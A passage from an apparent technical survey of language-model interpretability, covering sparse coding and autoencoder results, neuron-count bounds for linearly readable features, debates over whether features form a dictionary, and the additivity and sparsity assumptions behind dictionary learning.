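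Sparse coding beat the linear probe on new combinations by 92% to 83% with up to 500 features, but fell behind with more. A shortage of data may explain part of this. The training set stayed at 5,000 vectors, so with 5,000 features and ten active at a time, each feature was active in only about ten vectors. With 100 features, sparse coding reached a correlation of only about 0.5 on 100 vectors, when each feature was again active in about ten, but 0.98 on 1,000 vectors. The sparse autoencoders stayed at about 0.45 or lower even with 100,000 vectors.

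Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so the tests on real activations only measured how accurately a classifier sorted texts. For Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy over eight datasets was 95.8% with sparse coding, 95.6% with the raw activations and 94.6% with a Top-K autoencoder. These tests didn't hold out any combinations of concepts, so the evidence of failure on new combinations comes only from artificial data.

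### How many neurons linear reading takes

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, $h = Wz$. Linear accessibility means each feature also has a readout vector $u_i$ whose inner product with $h$ gives the feature's value to within ε.

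They asked how many neurons it takes to satisfy both conditions for every input with at most $k$ active features out of $F$, with values between −1 and +1. They proved that the smallest possible number $d$ satisfies

$$c_\varepsilon\,\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{F}{k} \;\le\; d \;\le\; C_\varepsilon\,k^2\log F,$$

where the constants depend only on ε. The lower bound requires $\varepsilon > k^{3/2}\sqrt5/\sqrt F$. Compressed sensing, which allows non-linear recovery, needs only on the order of $k\log(F/k)$ neurons. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons if $k$ stays fixed. The difference lies in how many features can be active at once.

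The factor $k^2$ comes from interference. The readout for feature $i$ is

$$\langle u_i, h\rangle = z_i\langle u_i,w_i\rangle + \sum_{j\ne i} z_j\langle u_i,w_j\rangle.$$

The sum can contain $k$ terms of the same sign, so keeping each inner product below $\varepsilon/k$ keeps the sum below $\varepsilon$. Random directions have inner products of about $1/\sqrt d$, so $d$ must grow with $k^2/\varepsilon^2$. It also needs a factor of $\log F$ to keep the inner product of every pair of features below the limit. A non-linear method can avoid the factor $k^2$ because it works out which features are active together and accounts for their contributions jointly.

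The lower bound shows that no arrangement can do much better. The inner products $\langle u_i,w_j\rangle$ form an $F \times F$ matrix of rank at most $d$. By a theorem of Alon, a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a sizeable off-diagonal entry. Garg and colleagues apply this to every large enough subset of features, then use Turán's theorem to find one readout that at least $2k$ other features disturb substantially. At least $k$ of these disturbances have the same sign, and activating those features together pushes the error above ε.

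They prove the same lower bound for deciding whether a feature is on or off, and show that adding a bias and an increasing activation function doesn't help. The encoder of a ReLU autoencoder has this form, so the bound applies to it too.

For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that non-linear recovery takes about 920 neurons and linear readout about 20,000. A typical transformer layer with 4,096 neurons would then have enough for non-linear recovery only. But both estimates assume the unknown constants are 1, so they show how the requirements grow without establishing what 4,096 neurons can do.

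The theorem also requires accuracy on every combination, but typical combinations need far fewer neurons because the interference partly cancels. With random directions, 4,096 neurons and 100 features active at value 1, the interference is usually around 0.16, but about 700 of the million inactive features would still read above 0.5. About 11,000 neurons would remove nearly all of these false positives on a typical input, and this number grows in proportion to $k$ rather than $k^2$. The $k^2$ requirement comes from rare combinations whose interference adds up, much as a surrogate needs more probes to be accurate on every input than on average.

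Garg and colleagues also show that a feature's readout vector can be almost orthogonal to that feature's direction, and that the directions of different features can be almost parallel. Each readout vector only has to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' directions. A mismatch between an autoencoder's encoder and decoder vectors therefore doesn't show that either is wrong.

### Whether the features form a dictionary

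A network's features could each correspond to a direction without its activation vector being the sum of those features. For example, a model could store 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space spanned by 50 attributes, such as size and furriness. One circuit could read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, and another could read the furriness direction to predict allergies.

The activation vector equals both a sum over animals and a sum over attributes, so adding the two sums gives twice the vector. Halving every coefficient corrects the total, but then the coefficients no longer match the values that circuits read. A dictionary of only animals splits the allergy circuit into a thousand small connections, while a dictionary of only attributes splits the elephant lookup into fifty small connections.

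One reply is that the attributes are the real units and the animals are only common combinations of them, so a good dictionary should contain "red" and "triangle" but not "red triangle". Such a dictionary would account for the activation vectors, but it wouldn't make the elephant lookup any simpler. Another reply is that a model probably gives each animal its own label direction, since it has to represent a tiny pink elephant as an elephant. A dictionary of labels and attributes might then work. Defenders of the example conjecture that the same problem would arise if each animal's direction is partly a label and partly a set of attributes.

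The dispute resembles the one over permutation networks, where cosets and matrix representations described the same neurons equally well. Researchers don't yet know how often language models have such overlapping descriptions. One proposed alternative is to first split the weights into simple circuits, then find which directions each circuit reads and writes.

A broader objection is to the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a model's whole computation consists of operations on such directions, each with a meaning people can understand. There is good evidence that models represent many concepts as directions, but it doesn't follow that a large enough dictionary would explain the whole computation. Given three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary might list nine coloured shapes instead of six properties, and at the extreme it could have one direction for each recorded vector.

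A direction might also hold an intermediate quantity, such as a loop counter, that example texts wouldn't explain. Other knowledge may not correspond to any direction. For example, a chess program that chooses a move by searching through thousands of continuations eventually stores its choice in a variable, but it may have no variable for the reasons behind it.

One reply is to separate the claim that features are directions from the claim that people can understand them. The loop counter is a counterexample only to the claim about understanding. The chess example is harder to answer, but how much it matters depends on what the dictionary is used for. An incomplete dictionary can still reveal a worrying feature, but not finding one doesn't show that the model lacks the corresponding behaviour. Probing the output over input combinations avoids this problem, because the output can be measured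 whether or not the model explicitly represents the reasons for it.

### What the activations have to supply

Learning a dictionary still requires assuming that features add linearly. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested this on an image model. They added its activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, then compared the sum with the vector for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the similarity was clearly above the baseline for the model's activations but not for the raw pixels. This supports approximate additivity, but the sample is small. A single concept can also need more than one direction, as in the modular addition networks, which represent a number as a point on a circle.

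Sparsity is harder to check because the training procedure imposes it. A Top-K autoencoder returns a fixed number of active features even if the activations have no sparse structure. Sparse features tend to be easier to understand. Klindt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to spot the word that didn't belong in a group. They were right 57% of the time for groups from ordinary word vectors and 71% for groups from sparse versions. But this doesn't answer Levine's question of whether a sparse autoencoder finds features that the network uses or only a convenient way to describe its activations.

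The recorded inputs must also vary enough to separate the features. If two features always occur together with the same strengths, one combined direction reproduces the activations as well as two separate ones. No algorithm can find the direction of a feature that never fires in the sample, and a feature as rare as the thirty-variable AND probably won't fire.
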